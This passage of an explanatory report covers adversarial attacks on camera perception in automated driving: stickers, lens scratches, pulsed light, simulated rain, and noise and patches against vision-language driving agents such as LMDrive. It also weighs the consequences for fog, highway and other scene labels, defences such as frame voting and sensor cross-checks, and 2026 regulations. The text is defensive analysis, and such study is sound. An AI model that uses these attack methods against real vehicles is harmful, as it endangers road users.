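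On real video, the sticker produced the chosen wrong label about half the time, averaged over five pairs of objects (49.6% in the abstract, 52% in the introduction). The classifier's accuracy dropped to 27%. In a digital simulation restricted to printable dots, accuracy on street signs fell from 64% to 18%, and the attack forced the chosen label 33% of the time on average over 50 random targets. The labels are for the main object in ordinary photographs, but this camera experiment is the closest in this section to an attack on a scene label, because the classifier gives each picture one label and a single pattern has to work on many pictures.

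The blur removes much of a whole-frame attacker's advantage over noise. In the linear classifier described earlier, the attacker moves each value in the direction set by its weight. A spot with a radius of 40 pixels covers about 5,000 pixels, or 15,000 values, and shifts them all towards one colour. If their weights are equal in size but random in sign, the effects mostly cancel, and each grey level of change moves the score only about 1/120 as far as it would if the attacker controlled each value separately.

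A coarse, blurry perturbation loses little of its effect if the classifier's neighbouring weights mostly have the same sign. A time-of-day classifier that relies on the darkness of the sky may have such weights, so this kind of perturbation could work better on it than on a classifier that relies on fine texture. None of the sticker experiments tested this.

Other materials give the attacker even less control. The same survey describes a coloured film between the lens and the object that tints the picture. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a concave or convex lens added to the camera makes objects seem nearer or farther away. Both change the whole frame, but the attacker can choose only a few properties, such as the film's colour or the lens's strength.

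In August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues presented a related attack at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) lists it as "Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors". Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, explains that the attacker places a specific tape over the camera or the LiDAR, the laser scanner that measures distance. Both sensors can be reached from outside the car, but the attacker has to touch them. Laskov gives no measurements, so the account indicates what access the attack needs but not how large its effect is.

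### Scratches that need a bright light

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. Scratches are less conspicuous than stickers. When a headlight or a bright reflection shines through a scratch, a streak appears across the picture. Without such a light, the picture looks normal.

The attacker needs unattended access to the camera once, for example while the car is parked or in for servicing. He et al. used two scratches, each described by an angle and a position, so they had only four numbers to choose. They searched for values that would make models misjudge the distance to a vehicle, using a model's outputs but not its gradients. The table shows how simulated scratches changed the estimated distance at night, relative to the true distance.

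| Depth model | Random scratches, mean | Optimised for "closer" | Optimised for "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

Four well-chosen numbers were therefore enough to push the estimates in either direction. The random scratches are a useful control, but their column gives a mean in which positive and negative shifts cancel, so a single scratch could shift an estimate more than the mean suggests.

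He and colleagues then engraved acrylic and glass covers and filmed with two synchronised cameras, one behind a scratched cover and one behind a clean one. As a car drove towards them, the largest shift in the model's distance estimate was almost 30%, when the car was about 20 metres away and the model estimated 26 metres. At night with the car's lights off, the scratched cover changed the estimates by only 0.1% to 1.6% on average.

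Even when both cameras had clean covers, their estimates at night differed by 3.3% for one model and 5.7% for another, probably because the headlights reached them at slightly different angles. The scratches caused clearly larger shifts. A study that compared an attacked camera with an earlier recording, or with a camera in a slightly different place, could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of an attack.

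### Light aimed at the camera

Domeke and colleagues used pulses of light to attack high dynamic range (HDR) cameras without touching them. These cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them into one picture, which works well only if the lighting stays the same throughout. When pulses brighten some exposures more than others, the merged picture can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

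The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera, but no knowledge of its software or of the model behind it. The attacker has very little control over the image, however. The pulses cannot set chosen pixels, and whether they brightened or darkened the image varied from camera to camera. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched strength. In the same comparison, images from two of the Raspberry Pi cameras were several times brighter.

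On a Wyze security camera, a third of the frames were at least 80% darker under pulsed light than under steady light. This comparison can exaggerate the darkening, because steady light had raised the picture's median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2. The pulses lowered it only from 11.2 to 9.0, so the typical frame changed little compared with no added light.

The Wyze camera also produced the closest result to a changed scene label in these experiments. It automatically switches on its spotlight or infrared mode when visibility is poor. It did so in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the twenty with steady or irregularly flashing light. However, the room was already dark, and Domeke and colleagues don't report how often the camera did this with no added light. It might have reacted the same way then, and judging the room dark would have been correct.

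HDR merging can't explain all of the disturbance, because a camera that took single exposures was also affected. Between 27% and 30% of that camera's frames were at least 50% darker than in the two comparison conditions.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the OpenPilot driving software, in a parked car with the light three metres in front of it. In one scene, the image became brighter overall, but the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's display showed neither the green path it shows for a clear road nor the red one it had shown for the cone. The researchers did not observe the software's internal outputs, so it is not known which part failed, and they did not measure any scene label.

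Distance and daylight severely limit the attack. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daylight it stayed below about 8% even at the closest settings. A car at 100 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.36 seconds, so a fixed light beside the road would disturb about 11 frames at 30 frames per second. A system that bases its weather label on several seconds of video could still label the weather correctly, because most of the frames would be undisturbed.

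Some attacks with light offer finer control. Many sensors read out a picture row by row, so a light that changes during the readout leaves stripes. Domeke and colleagues cite earlier work that used such stripes to erase objects or imitate traffic-light signals. In a picture with 720 rows, an attacker could choose at most 720 brightness values, one per row. That is far more than one value for the whole frame, but far fewer than 2.76 million separate values. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) reports another method, which uses lens flare and automatic exposure to project patterns into the camera, creating false objects or altering real ones.

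Keeping a pattern in place on a moving car is also hard. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Blinded by the Beam* that earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, which made them difficult to use in real time. None of these experiments used a real lens to test a pattern that changes each pixel value by only a few grey levels. The physical attacks that worked made much stronger and coarser changes, so they answer the objection about the sky but do not show that a typical digital perturbation could survive being captured by a camera.

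### Calculated patterns, crude disturbances and ordinary weather

Calculated patterns, crude disturbances and bad weather can all cause the same wrong label, but they need different remedies. A calculated pattern should do more harm than a random one of the same size. A crude disturbance, such as a blinding light, removes information that any model would need. Rain, fog and low sun occur without an attacker, and a vehicle will encounter them far more often than an attack.

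The night tests by He and colleagues include all of these. With the light source 15 degrees off the camera's axis, the optimised scratches shifted the estimated distance by 16.9%. With headlights pointing straight at the camera, the streak and the glare overexposed the picture, and the detector missed the car in every frame from the scratched camera, compared with 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With the headlights on full beam, it missed the car in every frame from both cameras. Ordinary glare was enough to cause this last failure, but someone who saw only the scratched camera's results might blame the scratches.

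The pulsed light belongs with the crude disturbances because Domeke and colleagues did not fit it to any model. Comparing their steady and irregular lights tests whether the timing of the pulses matters, but not the effect of a pattern to which a particular classifier is especially sensitive.

Adversarial rain should be compared with normal rain of equal magnitude, as Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) did in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*. They drew artificial rain streaks on images and adjusted the streaks' properties to mislead image classifiers and object detectors. The resulting rain may look natural, but it reduced the models' performance more than normal rain of the same magnitude, so the arrangement of the streaks mattered as well as their amount.

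Real storms may be less harmful than the adjusted rain in this comparison, because nobody controls where raindrops fall and a harmful arrangement may be very rare in nature. The arrangement would also have to last, but falling streaks change position from one frame to the next. Drops that stay on the lens could more plausibly produce a lasting pattern.

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) imitates rain, snow and hail on the lens by laying masks over digital images. The masks noticeably lowered the accuracy of neural networks on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. A one-pixel-wide mark on such an image covers the same share of the width as a 40-pixel-wide mark on a 1280-pixel-wide camera frame. A few marks can hide much of a small object, so the result can't be applied to driving frames, where signs of the weather are spread over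 the whole picture.

### When the perturbation looks like rain

When an attack adds visible rain to a dry scene, as with the digital weather attacks described earlier, "rain" may be a correct label for the picture, but on a real road it can still be wrong about the weather.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes translucent stickers with raindrop-like patterns that an attacker fixes over a lens. If a car with such a sticker drives on a dry road under a blue sky and its classifier labels the scene "rain", the label is wrong about the road, and the car might slow down for no reason. A person who saw only the drops might choose the same label. Spray from a lorry can have the same effect on a clean lens as the sticker.

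The same frame can be a success for the attacker if the label describes the picture and a failure if it describes the conditions outside, or the reverse, so the tester has to decide in advance which definition applies. For a label that describes the picture, several people should label the altered frames without knowing which ones are altered, and the tester should count an error only where they disagree with the classifier. For a label that describes the conditions, a rain gauge or a wetness sensor on the road is a better reference than any annotator.

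Some label changes are errors under both definitions. If artificial drops change the label from "rain" to "clear", the new label no longer matches what the picture seems to show. The same is true of a change from "highway" to "city street". A strong light in front of the camera may brighten a night frame without making it look like day to a person, so a change to "day" would normally be an obvious error.

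The pair of cameras that He and colleagues used could also test scene labels directly. Both cameras would first get clean covers, to measure how often their labels differ without an attack. One camera would then get a cover with a calculated pattern, and in later runs a random pattern of the same strength or plain water drops. Both would film the same roads in dry weather, in rain and at dusk, and a scene classifier would label every pair of frames. If the calculated pattern changed more labels than the random one, the classifier would have a weakness that an attacker could exploit through a real lens. If both changed about the same number, the developers would do better to keep the lens clean and train the classifier on images taken through dirty lenses.

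## What a wrong scene label does to driving

A wrong scene label can do harm only if the vehicle or its developers act on it. They could use the label to choose a speed, give a planner context, sort recorded data, or check whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its automated driving system is designed to work.

### Who might act on a scene label

A wrong scene label matters most in the ODD check, which can decide whether the car drives itself at all. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft UN rules on automated driving, lists what manufacturers must describe in an ODD, including road type, weather and lighting. BDD100K has labels for all three. The car then has to notice when conditions change. According to DGITM (2022), the French transport directorate, French traffic rules require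 the system to ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold or it expects they soon won't.

That judgement does not have to come from a camera. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) notes that the draft UN rules set out what a system must achieve without specifying its sensors or algorithms. The NDS Association, which maintains a standard for map data, describes a design in which a server evaluates ODD conditions from infrastructure and fleet data, while software in the car makes its own evaluation. Manufacturers seldom disclose which signals they use, so there is little public information about how much production cars rely on camera-based scene labels.

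Scene labels can also change a vehicle's settings. Li and colleagues suggest using them to adjust turning speed on slippery roads, lane position in roadworks, and the threshold at which an animal detector raises an alarm. Deer are more likely on a rural road at dusk than in a city at noon. Suppose a certain shape is 50 times as likely to appear in an image with a deer as in one without. The probability that the shape is a deer is then about 0.5% if one city scene in 10,000 contains a deer, and about 20% if one rural scene in 200 does. A car that brakes when the probability exceeds 10% would brake only in the rural scene, so mislabeling that scene as a city could prevent braking even if the attack did not affect the detector.

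Zhang, Lou and colleagues, in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), trained a network to label KITTI scenes "street" or "highway" so that they could set realistic speeds for simulated trips. It labelled 106 of 112 validation scenes correctly (94.64%). Moving vehicles started at 22 to 29 km/h in street scenes and 40 to 47 km/h in highway scenes. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so labelling a street as a highway would nearly triple it. The classifier was part of the test software rather than part of a car, and the attacks in the study targeted the object detector instead.

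With a VLM planner, the scene label may never exist as a separate value. In the robot cars that Wang and colleagues built, Dolphins took camera images as input and output commands such as "Keep going straight". LLaMA, a language model, converted these into wheel speeds and steering angles. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that perception errors can grow as they pass into planning and control, because there is little human oversight between these stages. But the disturbed image features may also cause both a wrong answer about the weather and a wrong command, in which case correcting the answer would not correct the command.

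Developers can also use scene labels to search recorded driving data. Li and colleagues built part of their dataset by searching an older dataset's labels for terms such as "tunnel" and "overhead bridge". A company could search its own recordings the same way, using labels from a classifier, though how companies sort their recordings is largely not public either.

### "Clear" for "fog", and the reverse

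Suppose a car's ODD excludes fog. The two possible errors would have these effects:

| Use of the label | Fog labelled "clear" | Clear weather labelled "fog" |
|---|---|---|
| ODD check | Automation continues in conditions it was not designed for | The car asks for a needless handover or stops |
| Choice of speed | The car drives too fast for the visibility | The car slows down for no reason |
| Context for a planner | The planner counts on seeing hazards early | The planner gives overcautious commands |
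| Sorting data | Foggy frames go missing from training and tests | Clear frames count as evidence about fog |

The speed error can be severe. A car at 120 km/h with half a second of reaction time and good grip needs about 98 metres to stop. If the fog hides everything beyond 50 metres and the car relies on its camera, it would still be travelling at about 92 km/h when it hit a stationary obstacle. Radar might detect the obstacle earlier.

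Labelling a clear scene "fog" is usually less dangerous than missing real fog. But if the label is used in an operational design domain (ODD) check, the error could make a car stop on a motorway or hand control to a driver who isn't ready.

Developers can choose which of the two errors is harder for an attacker to cause. If they consider missing fog 99 times as bad as a needless handover, the car should hand over whenever the probability of fog, p, exceeds 1%. In a classifier with only the labels "fog" and "clear", the raw score for "fog" minus the raw score for "clear" is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for a foggy frame with p = 0.9. An attacker has to shift this difference by 2.2 to make "clear" the more likely label, but by 6.8 to bring p below 1% and prevent the handover.

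The opposite attack becomes easier by about the same factor. On a clear frame with p = 0.001, the attacker would normally have to shift the gap by 6.9 to make "fog" the more likely label. With the 1% rule, a shift of 2.3 is enough to trigger a handover. Ordinary errors would also trigger more handovers, so the rule also needs low probabilities to be accurate.

Errors in sorted data affect driving more slowly, but they can make up most of the frames collected for a rare condition. If a million recorded frames include 1,000 foggy ones and a classifier labels 1% of the others "fog", nearly 10,000 clear frames end up in the fog collection. About nine in ten frames in that collection would be wrong, or slightly more if the classifier also missed some real fog. Developers have time to find such errors, because they can review a sample of the frames before using the collection to train or test a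 model.

### Driving under attack

When tests let an attacked model drive, they measure routes and collisions rather than scene labels. Wang and colleagues used the Carla simulator to test CAD, their attack that computes noise on CLIP. The target was LMDrive, a driving agent built on a language model. The test was closed-loop, so each wrong turn changed what the camera showed next.

The driving score combines the percentage of the route completed with the infraction score, which is 1 for a run without violations. The table gives averages over three runs, with the variation Wang and colleagues report. SGA, designed for general models that combine images and text, was the strongest of the other attacks.

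| Attack | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.29 ± 0.53 | 59.32 ± 6.69 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |
| PGD | 47.53 ± 0.99 | 56.06 ± 1.61 | 0.87 ± 0.02 |
| ADvLM | 46.99 ± 3.85 | 59.99 ± 0.98 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| SGA | 42.92 ± 2.16 | 54.89 ± 2.38 | 0.82 ± 0.01 |
| CAD | 39.99 ± 0.85 | 54.59 ± 2.10 | 0.77 ± 0.02 |

CAD lowered the driving score by 9.3 points, or 19%, which is far more than the variation between runs. The changes in route completion and infractions are less certain, because both varied considerably even without an attack. LMDrive also drove poorly before it was attacked, completing only 59% of its routes. On one route, it drove straight without the attack, but under attack it turned left and hit a fence.

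Wang and colleagues write that they attacked the camera images "at a frequency of every 50 frames". If they altered only one frame in 50, then 2% of the frames caused the whole drop. If they computed new noise every 50 frames and kept adding it in between, every frame was altered. The difference matters a great deal for defences that compare neighbouring frames.

The effect was larger in tests on robot cars, but those tests used a different kind of attack. Wang and colleagues drove two small vehicles, a JetBot and a LIMO, on a model road. Each vehicle drove three routes, three times per route with the attack and three times without it. A run counted as a success if the vehicle finished without a collision. The JetBot succeeded in seven of nine runs without the attack and two of nine with it. The LIMO succeeded in six of nine without the attack and none with it. Together they succeeded in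 13 of 18 runs without the attack and 2 of 18 with it, a drop of 61 percentage points.

These attacks used printed patches on a stop sign and on another vehicle, with no limit on how strongly the colours could change, so the results aren't evidence about faint noise across the whole frame. The tests also compared patched objects with unpatched ones, which doesn't separate the effect of the calculated pattern from the effect of covering part of a stop sign with something colourful. Testing random patches of the same size would have shown the difference.

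None of these tests isolates the effect of the scene label. A tester could do so without any perturbation by running a driving system in a simulator and replacing its weather label by hand, for example with "clear" in fog. Comparing those runs with normal ones would show how much the wrong label alone worsens driving. If the effect was small, a perturbation that changed only that label would matter little, even if it reliably changed the label.

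### Why detection scores and driving safety diverge

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a large drop in a model's accuracy makes driving less safe. They attacked two object detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, on 600 KITTI scenes for each setting. They then passed the detected objects to a planner, which had to find a route to a point 15 metres ahead in the same or a neighbouring lane.

The whole-frame attack was white-box PGD with one to four steps, which changed pixel values by 0.4 to 4 units. The patches were circles with a radius of up to 38 pixels. In the table, average precision measures how well the detector's boxes match the easiest objects, and the safe driving rate is the share of scenes in which the planner found a collision-free route that kept the car in its lane.

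| Detector | Attack | Average precision | Safe driving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSGN | None | 70.94% | 95.8% |
| DSGN | Whole frame, weakest setting | 21.99% | 96.0% |
| Stereo R-CNN | None | 56.47% | 95.3% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Patch at a random position | 53.17% | 80.1% |
| Stereo R-CNN | Patch in the direction of travel | 47.82% | 54.7% |

Faint noise over the whole frame severely reduced DSGN's precision but didn't make the driving less safe. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the noise mostly created ghost objects at the roadside, which lowered the precision score but didn't block the car. A patch barely changed Stereo R-CNN's precision but made the driving much worse, because ghost objects in the car's path do block it. With the patch in the direction of travel, the planner found a route in only 57.5% of scenes, down from 96.4%, so these failures caused most of the lost safety.

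The scoring rule may also explain part of the gap. A detected box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true box by more than 70%, so a box half a metre out of place could fail and still make the planner steer around the car.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the whole-frame attack had little influence on driving safety, but at its strongest setting it more than tripled the collision rate for lane changes to the right. The rate rose from 1.7% to 5.9% with DSGN and from 3.3% to 11.3% with Stereo R-CNN, or from about 9 to 30 collisions and from about 17 to 56, in roughly 500 planned manoeuvres each. These increases are small in percentage points compared with the collapse in precision, but they make the car much less safe.

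The planner also worked from one scene at a time and only over 15 metres. On a real road, a car that missed an object in one frame could find it in the next, or keep missing it until it was too late to brake.

With scene labels, an attack's effect on accuracy could also differ from its effect on driving. An attack that changed every "overcast" to "partly cloudy" would cut accuracy sharply without giving the car any reason to drive differently. An attack that changed only a few labels in a thousand would be far more dangerous if it changed "fog" to "clear" on a fast road. A useful test would therefore report both how often an attack changes the label and how often it changes the car's decision.

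### What incident records could show

All the attacks on vehicles described so far were experiments by researchers, so they don't show whether anyone has used a whole-frame perturbation against a car in traffic. A case would most likely appear in crash reports, recalls or official investigations, but finding none there would be weak evidence that none had happened.

To identify an attack, an investigator would need the exact frames the model received, because compressing a recording can erase a faint pattern. Even with those frames, a wrong label on a foggy road looks like an ordinary error. The investigator would have to compare the frames with those of a second camera, or check whether tiny random changes restored the correct label, and would have little reason to do either without suspecting an attack. If investigators recognised one attack in 20, there would be a 60% chance that they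 recognised none of ten attacks.

An empty record of attacks could also mean that nobody has tried one, since an attacker with access to the camera data has simpler options. So the record can't show how well scene classifiers would withstand an attack.

Better records would make the absence of reported incidents more informative. AAMVA has called for a central international database of safety incidents that would include cases of vehicles driving outside their ODD. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the new UN rules require vehicles to have a data storage system for automated driving. Whether that helps with this kind of attack depends on whether the system stores camera frames or only events such as braking and handovers.

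### Voting over several frames

A car can base its scene label on several frames instead of one. Suppose a weather classifier mislabels 20% of frames, roughly the rate of good classifiers on BDD100K, and the car takes a majority vote over five. If the errors are independent and always produce the same wrong label, the vote is wrong when at least three frames are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

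A majority vote over five consecutive frames would cut the error rate from 20% to about 5.8% if the errors were independent. At 30 frames per second, however, five frames span less than a seventh of a second and show nearly the same picture, so their errors are far from independent. If all five frames were right or wrong together half of the time and independent the other half, the error rate would be 12.9%, and if they always agreed, it would stay at 20%.

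A universal perturbation creates this kind of shared error because it adds the same pattern to every frame. Voting can help the attacker. If a pattern gives each frame a 75% chance of the same wrong label, independently of the others, a vote over five frames is wrong about 90% of the time.

Voting works much better against brief disturbances if the frames are further apart. In the earlier example, a fixed light beside the road disturbed about 11 consecutive frames at 100 km/h. If the car votes on one frame every two seconds, the light can affect at most one of the five votes. Spacing is less reliable against an attack that alters one frame in every 50, as the one on LMDrive may have done. At 25 frames per second, the altered frames would also be two seconds apart, so they could coincide with all five votes or with none. If the car chose frames at irregular moments, each chosen frame would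 have about a 2% chance of being altered.

Majority voting slows the response to real changes. When a car enters a bank of fog, three of its last five frames must show fog before the label changes. At one frame every two seconds, that takes four to six seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 111 to 167 metres. Developers could reduce this delay by letting a single "fog" label trigger caution while requiring a majority to return to "clear", but an attacker could then cause needless caution with a single frame.

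### Checking the label against other sensors

A car can check the scene label against other sensors and data that a change to the camera image doesn't affect. A clock and the car's position give the height of the sun, and a map gives the type of road. Chi, Msahli and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that rain, snow and fog weaken lidar signals, while millimetre-wave radar still works well in rain and snow. If the camera label is "clear" but the lidar loses distant objects that the radar still detects, the label may be wrong.

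Chi and colleagues also point out that camera and lidar models process different kinds of data, so an adversarial example for one can't mislead both. That holds for noise added to the camera image alone. It doesn't protect against an attacker with wider access, or against a fault that affects both sources:

| Scene label | Independent check | A fault they could share |
|---|---|---|
| "Day" or "night" | Clock and position | Malicious code that alters both the image and the clock |
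| "Highway" or "city street" | Map and position | Malicious code that alters both the image and the position |
| "Rain" | Rain sensor on the windscreen | Spray from a lorry that wets both the camera's view and the sensor |
| "Fog" | Lidar compared with radar | Dirt or tape over both the camera and the lidar |

Checks can also contradict a correct label. A clock will indicate daytime inside a dark tunnel, and a map may not show new roadworks. A position error of a few metres can place a car on a highway when the car is on the street next to it.

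Suppose a car checks its camera's "rain" or "dry" label against a rain sensor, and the camera label is wrong 20% of the time and the sensor 5%, independently. Both are wrong in only 1% of cases. If an attack makes the camera label wrong every time, the sensor still disagrees with it in 95% of cases. But they also disagree 23% of the time without an attack, so disagreement alone is poor evidence of tampering. The car needs a rule for handling disagreements, and assuming rain each time would make it drive cautiously on many dry roads.

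A more accurate camera classifier also makes the cross-check more useful. If its error rate were 2%, ordinary disagreements would drop to about 7%, and a long run of them would stand out.

### Rules and standards in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving, which take effect in different ways. One of them, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a harmonised standard that doesn't bind a country until that country adopts it, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that a country that can't adopt the regulation must tell the forum why in writing.

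The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month. But under an official notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of them do. It is therefore still pending in early December 2026.

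Both texts apply to systems that can do all of the driving within their ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over. They require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the negotiations, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. If a scene label can keep automation running, the safety case should show that the label is reliable and cover what happens when it is wrong.

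AAMVA wanted the draft to do more to keep vehicles inside their ODD. It suggested a standard way to indicate whether a system is engaged and within its ODD, which could include lights on the vehicle and recorded data. An indicator that relied on a wrong scene label would also be wrong, unless it drew on separate evidence.

Standards for describing an ODD can make the labels easier to check. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out categories such as road type, weather and illumination, and calls for objective boundaries. ASAM, an automotive standards body, is developing OpenODD, a companion format that software can interpret and that is meant to be measurable. A measurable limit, such as "visibility above 200 metres", gives testers a correct answer to compare a classifier's labels with, though neither standard makes the classifier more robust.

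UN Regulation No. 155, which predates the texts on automated driving, covers cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to run a management system that identifies cyber risks, protects vehicles against them and monitors for attacks. The regulation applies clearly to malicious code that alters camera frames, but less clearly to a sticker on the lens, because an attacker who uses a sticker never touches the car's software or data. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles and covers errors that an AI component makes without any hardware fault. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

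*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If a driver doesn't respond to a handover request, the car must bring itself to a state of minimal risk, so a false "fog" label could lead to such a manoeuvre if it triggers a handover request.

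Negotiators have also planned at least two rounds of amendments to the UN texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
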